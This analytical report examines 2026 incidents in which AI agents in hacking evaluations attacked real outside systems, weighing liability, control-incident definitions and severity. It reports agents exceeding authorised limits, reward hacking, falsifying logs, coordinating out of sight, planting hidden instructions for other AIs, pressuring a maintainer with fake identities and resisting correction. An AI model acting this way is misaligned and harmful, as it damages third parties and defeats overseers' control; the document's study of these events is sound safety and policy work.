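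The court found that Perplexity, an AI developer, had not accessed anything, but its reasoning depends on a user who directed the tool, so the ruling may not help developers in a hacking test. There, only the developer or the evaluator could fill that role, and the model ran on machines that they controlled. The court also limited its holding to the facts before it and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It was assessing Amazon's chances of success, and the case continues. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) adds that the agents in that case acted for human users and were not fully autonomous.

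If the testers are the users, the question is whether they intended the access. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that they might be liable, citing two older cases in which the defendant did not have to intend the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a CFAA claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had unintentionally damaged a customer's vehicle.

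Both cases show that a person can be liable for what software does after its release, but they are weaker precedents for spillover than they first appear because the access was intended. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant its update to reach customers' cars, even if they did not intend what followed. Anthropic's staff meant their model to attack machines in a simulation, so its access to real systems was unintended.

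Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory for companies that use AI agents, sorts cases by what the user asked the agent to do. If the user tells an agent to break into someone's systems, courts are likely to treat the agent as the user's tool. If the instructions are broad or vague, much depends on whether unauthorised access was a foreseeable result. Intent is hardest to prove when an agent has permission to look for flaws in a defined environment but leaves it and enters a third party's systems in a way nobody could have anticipated.

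Spillover has features of all three. The testers told the model to hack, and they had often switched off safeguards that would have stopped it. But they named a simulated target, and some of their instructions left the limits unclear. The case for criminal intent is therefore stronger than if an office assistant had unexpectedly broken into a website, but much weaker than if someone had told an agent to attack a real company.

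Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. A human tester who did the same would have had the intent that the CFAA requires, but a court would have to extend the law considerably to attribute the model's awareness to Anthropic, as it might attribute an employee's. Newman (2026), in *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees Are a Messy New Legal Frontier*, notes that the agents in agency law, which governs when one party acts for another, have always been human. Lowenstein Sandler expects a model's awareness to affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but not to settle the question of intent.

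### Recklessness and later knowledge

A person is reckless, roughly, when they know of a serious risk and take it without justification. Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could be reckless if it gives a capable model hacking tasks, disables the model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to outside networks. They rely on § 1030(a)(5)(B), which they say has a built-in recklessness standard.

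But recklessness in that provision applies only to the damage. The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. A developer that recklessly ran a dangerous test, without intending to access any outside system, would not meet that condition. The argument works only if a court treats launching the test as intentional access to whatever the model reaches, and no court has done so.

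It also ranks the incidents oddly. Among the testers, UK AISI comes closest to the conduct that Cohen and colleagues describe, because it deliberately switched off the safeguards and opened the internet connection, although its agents caused no known harm. Anthropic comes less close because it did not know that its models were connected, yet those models took data from real companies.

Ryan Calo, a co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says a defendant would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. This is stricter than the usual meaning of recklessness and closer to knowledge. If a court adopted Calo's description, a developer that only underestimated its model would be safe from prosecution.

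In UK law, recklessness about impairment can be enough under section 3, but the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap because it is unclear whether it is an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm. The firm suggests legislators may have to consider whether this should be a crime.

A prosecutor might also try to prove wilful blindness, which lets a court treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that a defendant both believe the fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Failing to read thousands of transcripts does not meet that standard by itself, but deciding to leave them unread because somebody suspected what they contained might meet it.

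An unintentional intrusion does not become intentional because of what staff learn afterward, but that knowledge can affect their liability for what they do next. If Anthropic had found the open connection in April and continued the tests, a prosecutor could have argued that it intended later intrusions or at least knowingly risked them. Instead, Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations when it found signs of internet access.

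OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs by the time the company resumed its cyber evaluations, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. Alston & Bird lists ignored warnings and disabled safety controls among the facts that could make intent easier to prove. But OpenAI applied fixes before it resumed, and there is no public evidence that its staff expected an attack on an outside company, so the warnings support a claim of carelessness much better than a claim of intent.

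Future defendants will find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen the outcome. Calo thinks that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", and Mishcon de Reya makes a similar point about the next organisation in OpenAI's position. Foreseeability mainly helps a prosecutor where recklessness is enough, because an outcome can be foreseeable without being intended.

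### The policy on good-faith research

In May 2022 the US Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. Its policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The findings must be used primarily to improve the security or safety of the kind of device or service accessed, or of its users.

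The policy concerns the purpose of accessing the particular computer. Anthropic's model entered a real company's systems to find a flag, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find a way to cheat. Neither was trying to find a flaw so that somebody could fix it, and the developers learned mostly about their models. Developers could argue that their tests meet the policy's description because they measure hacking ability to protect the public and isolate the tests to avoid harm, but that is the purpose of the tests, not of accessing these computers.

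A developer might reply that better knowledge of AI hacking eventually makes every website safer. This very generous reading of the policy would protect almost any intrusion that taught the intruder something about attacks. The requirement to avoid harm is also hard to reconcile with some of the conduct, such as an agent's use of fake identities against a volunteer maintainer in UK AISI's test.

A more basic problem is that the policy protects researchers who deliberately access a computer for a good reason, whereas these testers say they never meant to access the affected parties' computers. Another part of the policy helps them more. Under it, prosecutors should charge unauthorised access only if the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. If Anthropic's staff did not know that the machines were connected, this condition would rule out a federal charge against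 them whether or not the test counts as research.

The policy guides federal prosecutors but does not bind state prosecutors or prevent affected parties from suing, and the department can change it. Federal priorities have also shifted since 2022. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA enforcement against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order does not expand the statute, as Alston & Bird points out, so prosecutors still have to prove intent.

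### The company that shared a fictional target's name

The company that shared a name with Anthropic's fictional target clearly suffered a security breach. It had not authorised the test, and a model took its credentials and several hundred rows from its database. This compromised the confidentiality of its data, so it would also be an incident under the statutory definition that NIST uses. Both classifications hold even though the names matched and the company did not notice the intrusion.

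The incident could also have been a personal data breach, depending on whether the rows or credentials related to identifiable people and whether the GDPR applied to the company. Outsiders can't check either point because Anthropic did not name the company.

Most elements of § 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA seem to be present, because the model entered a protected computer without authorisation and obtained information. Under the "gates-up-or-down" test in *Van Buren*, the gates were down, meaning the model was not entitled to access the computer, and using stolen credentials did not change that. The missing element is a person who intended the access, since Anthropic's staff believed that the target was fictional and the network closed. Irregular knew in general that fictional names could match real ones, but missing one match looks like negligence rather than intent.

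Section 1030(a)(5)(B) would not apply either, because the intended access is still missing, and copying data probably does not count as damage. A charge under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act would fail for lack of knowledge. On the public evidence, the event was a security breach but probably not a crime by anyone at Anthropic or Irregular. Evidence that someone had noticed the connection and let the runs continue would change that assessment.

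### The UK institute's agents

UK AISI's test is harder to classify because its agents dealt with outsiders in several ways. They opened accounts with GitHub and other providers, which offer accounts to the public. Nobody has reported that this compromised the providers' systems or data, so it was not a security breach. It was not a personal data breach either, because registering did not give the agents unauthorised access to anyone's personal data.

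The violation of GitHub's terms of service can count as an incident under the second part of the U.S. Code definition, even if it compromised nothing. GitHub could therefore reasonably record an incident without having suffered a breach. Lowenstein Sandler considers breach of contract the most immediate legal claim in such a case.

A CFAA charge over the accounts would be weak. *Van Buren* left open whether a contract can make access unauthorized, but the Justice Department's 2022 policy largely answers the question for federal prosecutors. The department does not consider it sufficient for a charge that someone violated an access restriction in a website's terms of service, or used a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them. Intent would also be hard to prove, since the institute did not mean its agents to attack anything outside the range.

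The attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project failed, so it did not compromise the project. It was still arguably an incident, because the statutory definition includes imminent threats and only the maintainer's refusal kept the code out. The CFAA also covers attempts, but an attempt requires intent, and no staff member is known to have had that intent.

The agents may have compromised one system. According to Lowenstein Sandler, they briefly reached a third party's isolated test container, probably the one in which a member of the public opened their suspicious code. That person agreed to run the code to examine it, but this does not mean they agreed to let an agent use the container. If the agent gained any control there, it compromised the container, although the isolation kept the effect small. It is therefore safer to say only that the agents did not compromise the services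 where they opened accounts.

### What no court or prosecutor has decided

No court has decided whose intent counts under the CFAA when a model enters a system that no person chose. Courts also have not decided whether launching a hacking test can amount to intentional access to systems outside the test, or whether a model's recognition that a target is real can count as its operator's knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity addresses none of these questions. The Justice Department has not said publicly whether it considers spillover to be good-faith research.

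No criminal charges over the 2026 incidents are publicly known. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement, according to Lowenstein Sandler. The FBI declined to comment in July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). In August, Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether law enforcement had contacted them about possible computer misuse offences, and none answered.

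State authorities have taken the strongest action. The California Department of Justice subpoenaed OpenAI, and Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports Attorney General Rob Bonta's view that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. On 16 November he announced a lawsuit against the company. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the state's allegations that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate monitoring and safeguards, and obstructed the state's investigations. The complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". California has yet to prove these allegations, and a finding that the attack was foreseeable would not establish that anyone at OpenAI intended it.

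## When a test becomes a loss of control over the model

Whether an outsider has suffered a security breach depends on what the intruder did to the outsider's system. Loss of control is about whether the agent stayed within the limits its operator set. The operator is whoever runs the agent, so in a hacking test it can be the developer, the evaluator or both. An agent can exceed its operator's limits without affecting any outsider. It can also break into an outsider's system because its operator told it to, which is a breach but not a loss of control.

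*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" broadly enough to include a single agent that briefly exceeds its task. Such events are much more ordinary than what people often mean by "loss of control", which is a future in which nobody can stop an AI system. The agencies wrote the document mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

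### The agencies' definition

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, but they must define the task's intended scope or ensure human oversight. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside.

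The agencies do not define "significant". They apply the word to the agent's actions and treat the degree of impact separately, as one factor in an incident's severity. A serious attempt that fails can therefore presumably qualify, but opening one forbidden web page probably doesn't. For cases in between, the agencies advise organisations to set their own criteria in advance.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it. A footnote lists prompt injection, in which an attacker plants commands in text that the agent reads, and a backdoor deliberately built into the model as examples of adversarial direction. The agencies count the resulting actions as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The National Law Review interprets this to mean that the classification depends on whether the agent itself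 departed from its mandate.

One of UK AISI's agents left hidden instructions for other AI systems, which illustrates how this exclusion could work. If a stranger's coding assistant had obeyed the instructions, its actions would have counted as instructed, because an attacker had directed them. The agent that wrote the instructions would still have acted uninstructed.

Implicit limits are necessary because no operator can list everything an agent must not do. But they also let an operator claim after an incident that it had set a limit nobody had mentioned beforehand. Following the agencies' advice to give agents a clearly stated scope, with any restrictions and rules of engagement, would make disputes over such claims rarer.

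A near-miss is an event that did not lead to a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A near-miss can happen without any agent misbehaving. For example, an open internet connection in a supposedly sealed test would probably qualify even if no model used it.

OpenAI's records include both near-misses and control incidents. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. According to OpenAI, it tried and failed to get online through the internal service that supplied software packages, which fits the definition of a near-miss. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded with the same type of attack. That was a control incident, and it happened more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

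A control incident can also be a security breach, as when an agent breaks into an outsider's system without being told to. But the agencies list several control incidents outside computer security, such as an agent that operates physical machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorisation. The first message board at OpenAI is a milder example. Agents that were supposed to work alone used credentials OpenAI had given them to leave each other notes, without exploiting any flaw. They got around a limit on their conduct, but calling this a breach of the service would be an exaggeration.

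### Hugging Face and the UK institute's runs

The attack on Hugging Face clearly meets the definition. OpenAI had authorised each agent to attack only one piece of software. This limit appeared in some agents' reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues quote one example: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

The agents' orders to each other complicate matters slightly. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken requests on the message board as instructions, and one researcher told Wijk's team that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

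If the second agent counts as an adversarial source, the first agent's action was technically instructed. The attack as a whole would keep the same classification, because the definition covers groups of agents and nobody outside the group had directed the attack. The definition would also fail its purpose if agents could keep an incident from counting as a loss of control by giving each other orders.

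Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the agents in UK AISI's case were deliberately given internet access, so they did not have to defeat any technical control to get online. They exceeded a largely implicit limit, the edge of the range.

Even so, this was a control incident. An agent that invents identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code is interacting with outsiders without authorisation, which is one of the agencies' examples. The maintainer's refusal does not change that. Some of the 19 unsanctioned actions, such as registering an account, may not have been significant by themselves. The mistake in the prompt may have given some agents a reason to leave the range, but nobody had told them to.

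Both groups of agents acted outside the task their operators had set, so the two cases differ much more as security breaches than as control incidents.

### Attacks that the instructions seemed to invite

The attack on the company that shared a fictional target's name is harder to classify as instructed or uninstructed. Opus 4.7 had instructions to attack a company with that name, and it did. But those instructions also included the false claim that it was in a simulation without internet access.

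Anthropic's account suggests that this was not a loss of control over the model. The task set no limits on where to look for the flag, and the company points out that a model in a capture-the-flag scenario is by design told to attack an external system, so attacking one was in line with the task.

Irregular, by contrast, stresses that the instructions gave the simulated target's internal addresses, and that models went after the real domain "despite receiving no such instructions". In one run, the model also strayed to another site with a somewhat similar name and picked up credentials that someone had posted there publicly.

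Both accounts can be true, because giving a model the target's address does not forbid it to look elsewhere. Each company's emphasis also suits its own interests, since Anthropic's makes its model look obedient and Irregular's makes its scenario look well specified. Outsiders cannot compare the exact wording because Anthropic said in July that it could not yet release the transcripts from this case.

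Whether anyone directed the action depends on how one describes it. The model was instructed to attack the company with that name, but nobody instructed it to leave the given addresses and attack a computer on the internet. The second description is more useful because the definition concerns the operator's limits, and both companies meant the exercise to stay inside the simulation. Telling the model that it was in a simulation also implied that only simulated systems were targets. The statement about internet access is weaker evidence of a limit because it described the environment without forbidding anything.

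Anthropic could object that a model cannot compromise a control that people forgot to switch on. The agencies partly anticipate this, because their examples of control incidents include exploiting "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". But "exploiting" suggests more than using an open connection without realising what it is, so it remains doubtful whether the early part of these runs counts as a control incident.

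There is much less doubt about what Opus 4.7 did after it recognised that the company was real, because an instruction to attack a simulated company does not authorise an attack on a real one. On this reading, all four runs had become control incidents by the time the model carried on regardless.

The malicious package is an easier case. Mythos 5 devised the plan itself, and nobody had told it to attack PyPI or the security company whose credentials it took. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "surely not the intended solution". Its accounts with outside providers and its attempts to raise money resemble the unauthorised communications and payments on the agencies' list.

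The definition does not mention what the agent believed. Whether an action is uninstructed depends on what the operator directed, so even a sincere mistake can lead to a control incident. The model's action could therefore be uninstructed even if the model thought that the registry was simulated and was attacking the fictional company by a plausible route.

### A faulty harness or a misaligned model

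Classifying an event as a control incident does not identify its cause, which determines the remedy. Engineers can reconfigure a faulty harness, but a misaligned model, one that tends to act against its developer's intentions, needs further training.

In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had used an open connection and not broken out of anything. The prompt contained false information, the models had kept working on the assigned task, and Anthropic saw no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own. It also thought a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept them off the internet.

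These reasons explain how the models reached real systems better than they explain what the models did there. Most runs of Irregular's scenario stayed inside the simulation, so the open connection made an attack possible but not inevitable. Anthropic also writes that the models that kept going after recognising a real system did so because they assumed this was part of the challenge, but it mentions that reasoning for only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs.

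Anthropic was more cautious about Mythos 5 in its July account. It conceded that the model's efforts to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour, regardless of what the model believed, and that the distinction between the two types of failure is not perfectly clear.

Irregular doubts that the shared-name case shows anything notable about a particular model, because the real website was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. This is a reasonable point about the models' skill, but it does not explain why some models used that skill on a real company.

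Anthropic revised its diagnosis in September after a much larger search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the additional incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outsiders' systems in January. Anthropic did not discover it until August. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and reports no other cases of similar or greater severity. All four incidents involved the same evaluator and the same kind of open connection.

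According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a commentary on the revision, Anthropic now includes recklessness among the failures it identifies, meaning a tendency to keep trying to solve the assigned task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic says it already knew of such failures in other settings, such as Claude Fable 5 rationalising price-fixing, but that they have become more severe. The open connection is still part of the explanation, but recklessness is a property of the model, so the September account is harder to reconcile with the July judgement that the harness was mainly at fault.

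OpenAI attributed more of its incident to the models. Its August account identified four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI also acknowledged failures in its safeguards. It was not running the systems that monitor its models' reasoning on these evaluations, and it estimates that the current version of those systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to CyberScoop's summary, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

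A follow-up test shows how hard it is to separate the two. OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt (standing instructions) and harness. This supports blaming the harness, because the model behaved much better in a different setup. But it also means that the model had a dangerous tendency for the harness to suppress, and somebody could later run the same model in a less protective harness.

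OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario", the product of a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The full combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's own training data show that training had already strengthened some of the behavior behind the attack. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use, and were sometimes rewarded for it. In one case, OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward.

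### Whether a mistaken belief excuses the model

Anthropic argues that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on the model's understanding of its situation. This argument has some merit. Cyber ranges commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that the target is real. A model that attacks a real server after its operator has told it that everything is simulated may be trying to do what its operator wants.

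This excuse does not cover what Opus 4.7 did after it recognised a real company. Where it decided that the company must be part of the exercise, it was assuming it had permission, and the description of the exercise as a simulation gave it little reason to assume that. The excuse is weaker still for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues checked some of the transcripts for agents that concluded the attack was an intended part of their task, and found none.

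Mythos 5 is a harder case because it apparently still thought it was in a simulation. However, it knew that publishing the package would be wrong outside a simulation, and it accepted weak evidence for the conclusion that let it continue. The internal research model had the same false information and still recognised a real target, so the prompt made the mistake easier to make but not unavoidable.

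It is much worse for a model to mistake a real system for a simulation than the reverse. The first mistake may lead it to attack a stranger's system, while stopping during a simulation only loses the evaluator a test result. A model that is unsure should therefore stop or ask before a step such as publishing malware.

A model that stops at every realistic detail will appear less capable than it is. Evaluators can reduce this problem by stating precisely which systems are in scope and giving the model a way to ask about others, so they don't need models to assume that any system within reach is a permitted target.

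It is also difficult to establish what a model believed. Anthropic's July account relied on the models' written reasoning. In September the company conceded, in a passage that noze quotes, that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was the model's own words. It has since resampled the transcripts to see how else the model might have continued, probed the model outside the original context and analysed its internal activity. Any excuse based on the model's beliefs is therefore less certain than the July account made it seem.

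### What METR found about motive and cause

The best independent evidence on motive concerns the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. Each agent could be labeled with more than one motive.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
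| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive in about 60% of the sample was to learn about the scorer, the program that would grade the agents' work. In about 30%, it was to find solutions or other agents' records. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully.

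The agents focused so much on the scorer because they wrongly expected a grader to check how they had obtained their flags. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected this check from it, but OpenAI's version did not make it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving their tasks, so they could have submitted them and received full marks. Attacking Hugging Face did not help them even with their own goal of scoring well.

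The agents also showed some restraint. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed it as social engineering, and the first complied, but the attack on Hugging Face continued. The researchers found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried. Many agents wanted to falsify their records, mainly to deceive the automated scorer and only rarely to deceive people.

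This evidence suggests that agents can escape their operators' oversight without being hostile to them. The agents were mostly pursuing a better score and went along with others doing the same. That is little comfort to the companies whose systems they enter, because such ordinary goals could arise in many other tests.

However, these findings also rely on the agents' written reasoning, which Anthropic now considers insufficient evidence of what a model believes. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis, and Wijk and colleagues could check only some of the work by hand. According to the National Law Review, the agencies' October practices recommend that people verify the key facts of a control incident and that models from outside the family involved cross-check them.

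Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI says that agents learned to collaborate through an official tool, then began collaborating through improvised channels, and that training reinforced the habit. This explanation is plausible, but it draws on records that outsiders have not examined. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR acknowledges that such work could take weeks or months, compared with the six days its team spent at OpenAI.

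Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review of its incidents with METR, including access to all the transcripts. Two later METR publications about Anthropic have a different purpose, and neither independently tests the company's explanation of why its models attacked real companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although the company made no redactions. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's September assessment left out Mythos 5's conduct in UK AISI's test, which the company plans to assess separately.

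## Measuring severity and counting incidents

Classifying an event as a security breach, a control incident or both does not show how severe it was. Unauthorised payments by an agent and the theft of a company's credentials by an agent can both be control incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set severity scores for such events in advance, but leave a common scale to future work. For now, anyone grading the 2026 cases has to borrow scales made for other purposes.

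### The OECD's definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, classifies AI events by the harm they cause. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

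- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A serious AI incident involves a death or a serious form of one of these harms. Disruption to critical infrastructure must also be irreversible to qualify. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "serious", and each jurisdiction may draw the line differently. Several small incidents can add up to a serious one.

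An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. The OECD uses "near miss" when no harm occurred, whereas the US agencies use it when no control incident occurred. UK AISI's July test was a control incident under the agencies' definition, but if it harmed nobody, it was only a hazard under the OECD's.

Harm to property includes financial and reputational harm to organisations. A company that has to pay for an investigation after an intrusion has therefore arguably suffered harm, even if nobody misused its data.

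The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects events from public sources. Its entry on Anthropic's first three cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests*, classifies them as an AI incident because of harm to rights and property. The entry's explanation is AI-generated, and a notice warns readers not to treat the entry as the OECD's official view.

The label is probably right for the company that lost credentials and working data, but the explanation treats unauthorised access as harm to property in itself. Access is not on the OECD's list and has to lead to something that is, such as a financial loss. This is harder to show for the third organisation because Anthropic described no effect beyond the break-in.

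The monitor has a second entry on the same three cases, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*. It gives the same classification as the first but lists economic harm instead of harm to rights. A third entry, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), combines Anthropic's cases with those of OpenAI and Meta. Anyone who counted entries would count Anthropic's cases three times.

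### Two cases on four scales

US federal agencies have reported intrusions in a standard form since 2017. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, an agency rates the effect on its services (functional impact), the type of information compromised (information impact) and how predictable its recovery is (recoverability). CISA then adds factors such as the type of attacker and the part of the network involved.

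According to the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies, CISA's scoring system gives each answer a score and each category a weight. The weighted average, from 0 to 100, determines the level: baseline, low, medium, high, severe or emergency. Outsiders can't reproduce CISA's scores because the public version of the calculator, US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, uses made-up settings. They can only compare a case with the descriptions of the categories and levels.

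The UK's National Cyber Security Centre grades attacks mainly by who was hit and how badly. Its *Categorising UK cyber incidents* describes six categories, from a national emergency (Category 1) to a localised incident (Category 6).

A newer scale grades what an AI agent did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) has seven levels:

| Level | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing harmful |
| L1 | Attempted a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
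| L2 | Completed a reversible action that affected only the current user |
| L3 | Completed an irreversible action that affected only the current user |
| L4 | Affected another party, an external address or a shared resource |
| L5 | Expanded its privileges, for example by obtaining an access token |
| L6 | Completed a chain of harmful actions that became more severe |

The grade is the highest level the agent reached during the run. The scale measures how agents behave when someone attacks them, for example by planting malicious instructions, so applying it to agents that acted without being instructed to is an adaptation.

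The attack on Hugging Face and the UK AISI agent's attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project are useful to compare because only one succeeded. These grades are unofficial and based on public accounts.

| Scale | Attack on Hugging Face | Attempt on the open-source project |
|---|---|---|
| OECD: harm caused | AI incident | AI hazard, if it harmed nobody |
| CISA: consequences for the affected organisation and the country | Low or medium | Baseline |
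| NCSC: type of victim and impact | Category 4 or 5 | Category 6 |
| *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*: the agent's actions | L6 | At least L4 |

On CISA's scale, the theft of private code from Hugging Face is a breach of proprietary information. The stolen infrastructure credentials might put the incident in the much higher category of core credential compromise. Hugging Face's first disclosure mentions stolen data and credentials but no outage, which suggests a low functional impact. However, CISA gives a compromised administrator account as its example of a significant impact on a critical service, so control of production machines might count as a significant impact even without an outage.

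CISA's overall levels refer to national concerns such as public health, economic security and public confidence. An intrusion into one company would usually rank low, though the publicity around this one might have affected public confidence enough to justify a medium rating. The NCSC category depends on whether Hugging Face counts as a small or medium-sized organisation and on how serious the impact was.

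The attempt on the open-source project had no known effect on services or data, so it belongs at CISA's baseline. It may still fall in the NCSC's lowest category, which includes attacks on individuals, because the agent put pressure on a volunteer maintainer. On the action-based scale, the malicious code alone would rate L1 because the maintainer rejected it. But the agent's messages and files reached real people, which raises the grade to at least L4.

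The two cases therefore had very different effects, but the agents behaved fairly similarly. The effects matter more for an affected party deciding how urgently to respond. A developer deciding whether to keep running a model should give more weight to the behaviour, since a model that failed only because a volunteer was careful may succeed next time.

None of these scales measures how hard it is to make an agent stop. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic's review of the UK AISI case found that once Mythos 5 had started the attack, it was very hard to steer the model off it, even by telling it that the developers were real. An agent that backs down when corrected is much less dangerous than one that does not, even if both reach L4.

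Scales that include catastrophes put both cases far from the top. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, defines a severe privacy harm as one that affects more than a million people and a severe financial loss as one of at least $100 million. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) has a category called "deviation" for events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain. UK AISI's case fits this description well, but Hugging Face's fits less well because OpenAI took a week to realise its agents were responsible and later found another version of the main model still in use.

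Some cases can't be graded for severity from public information. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Meta's model changed another company's internal systems. This compromised the systems' integrity, but Meta has not explained what the model changed. It could have been anything from a harmless test file to a disabled security control.

### What "no harm found" means

A finding of no harm is more reassuring when the records are good enough that investigators would probably have found any harm that occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that an intrusion initially has a 20% chance of having caused further damage. If the available records would reveal such damage 95% of the time, a search that finds nothing reduces the chance to about 1%. If they would reveal it only half the time, the chance is still about 11%.

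An affected party's failure to notice an incident is weak evidence that nothing happened, because its monitoring may have been poor. Its logs may also have been deleted by the time someone tells it what to look for. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion column by an executive at the security vendor Mitiga, states that logs are typically kept for 90 days. The column reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system, which would leave less than a week to save the earliest logs.

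Anthropic found its January incident only in August, when a company with typical logs could no longer have investigated the intrusion properly.

The developer's transcripts may last longer, but they mainly show what the model sent and received. They don't show whether somebody later used a password or file that the model had left in public. In UK AISI's test, one agent found and reused an access token that another had exposed, and a stranger could have done the same. Transcripts can also be wrong. In the Hugging Face case, some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries.

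The meaning of a finding also depends on whose systems it covers. Irregular wrote that it had "no evidence of a customer's systems being breached or customer's data being leaked". Its customers are AI developers, so this statement does not cover the companies that their models entered. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that the sentence is probably true as intended, but that its placement could mislead readers. Anthropic had already reported that a model took credentials from a real company and reached its production database.

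UK AISI's finding is stronger. Its staff stopped the agents within days of the first unsanctioned action, and it told The Record that it had notified the people and platforms affected. Those notified could still check recent logs. But UK AISI could notify only the people it knew about. Its agents had left hidden instructions for other AI systems, and someone whose coding assistant followed those instructions might not have noticed.

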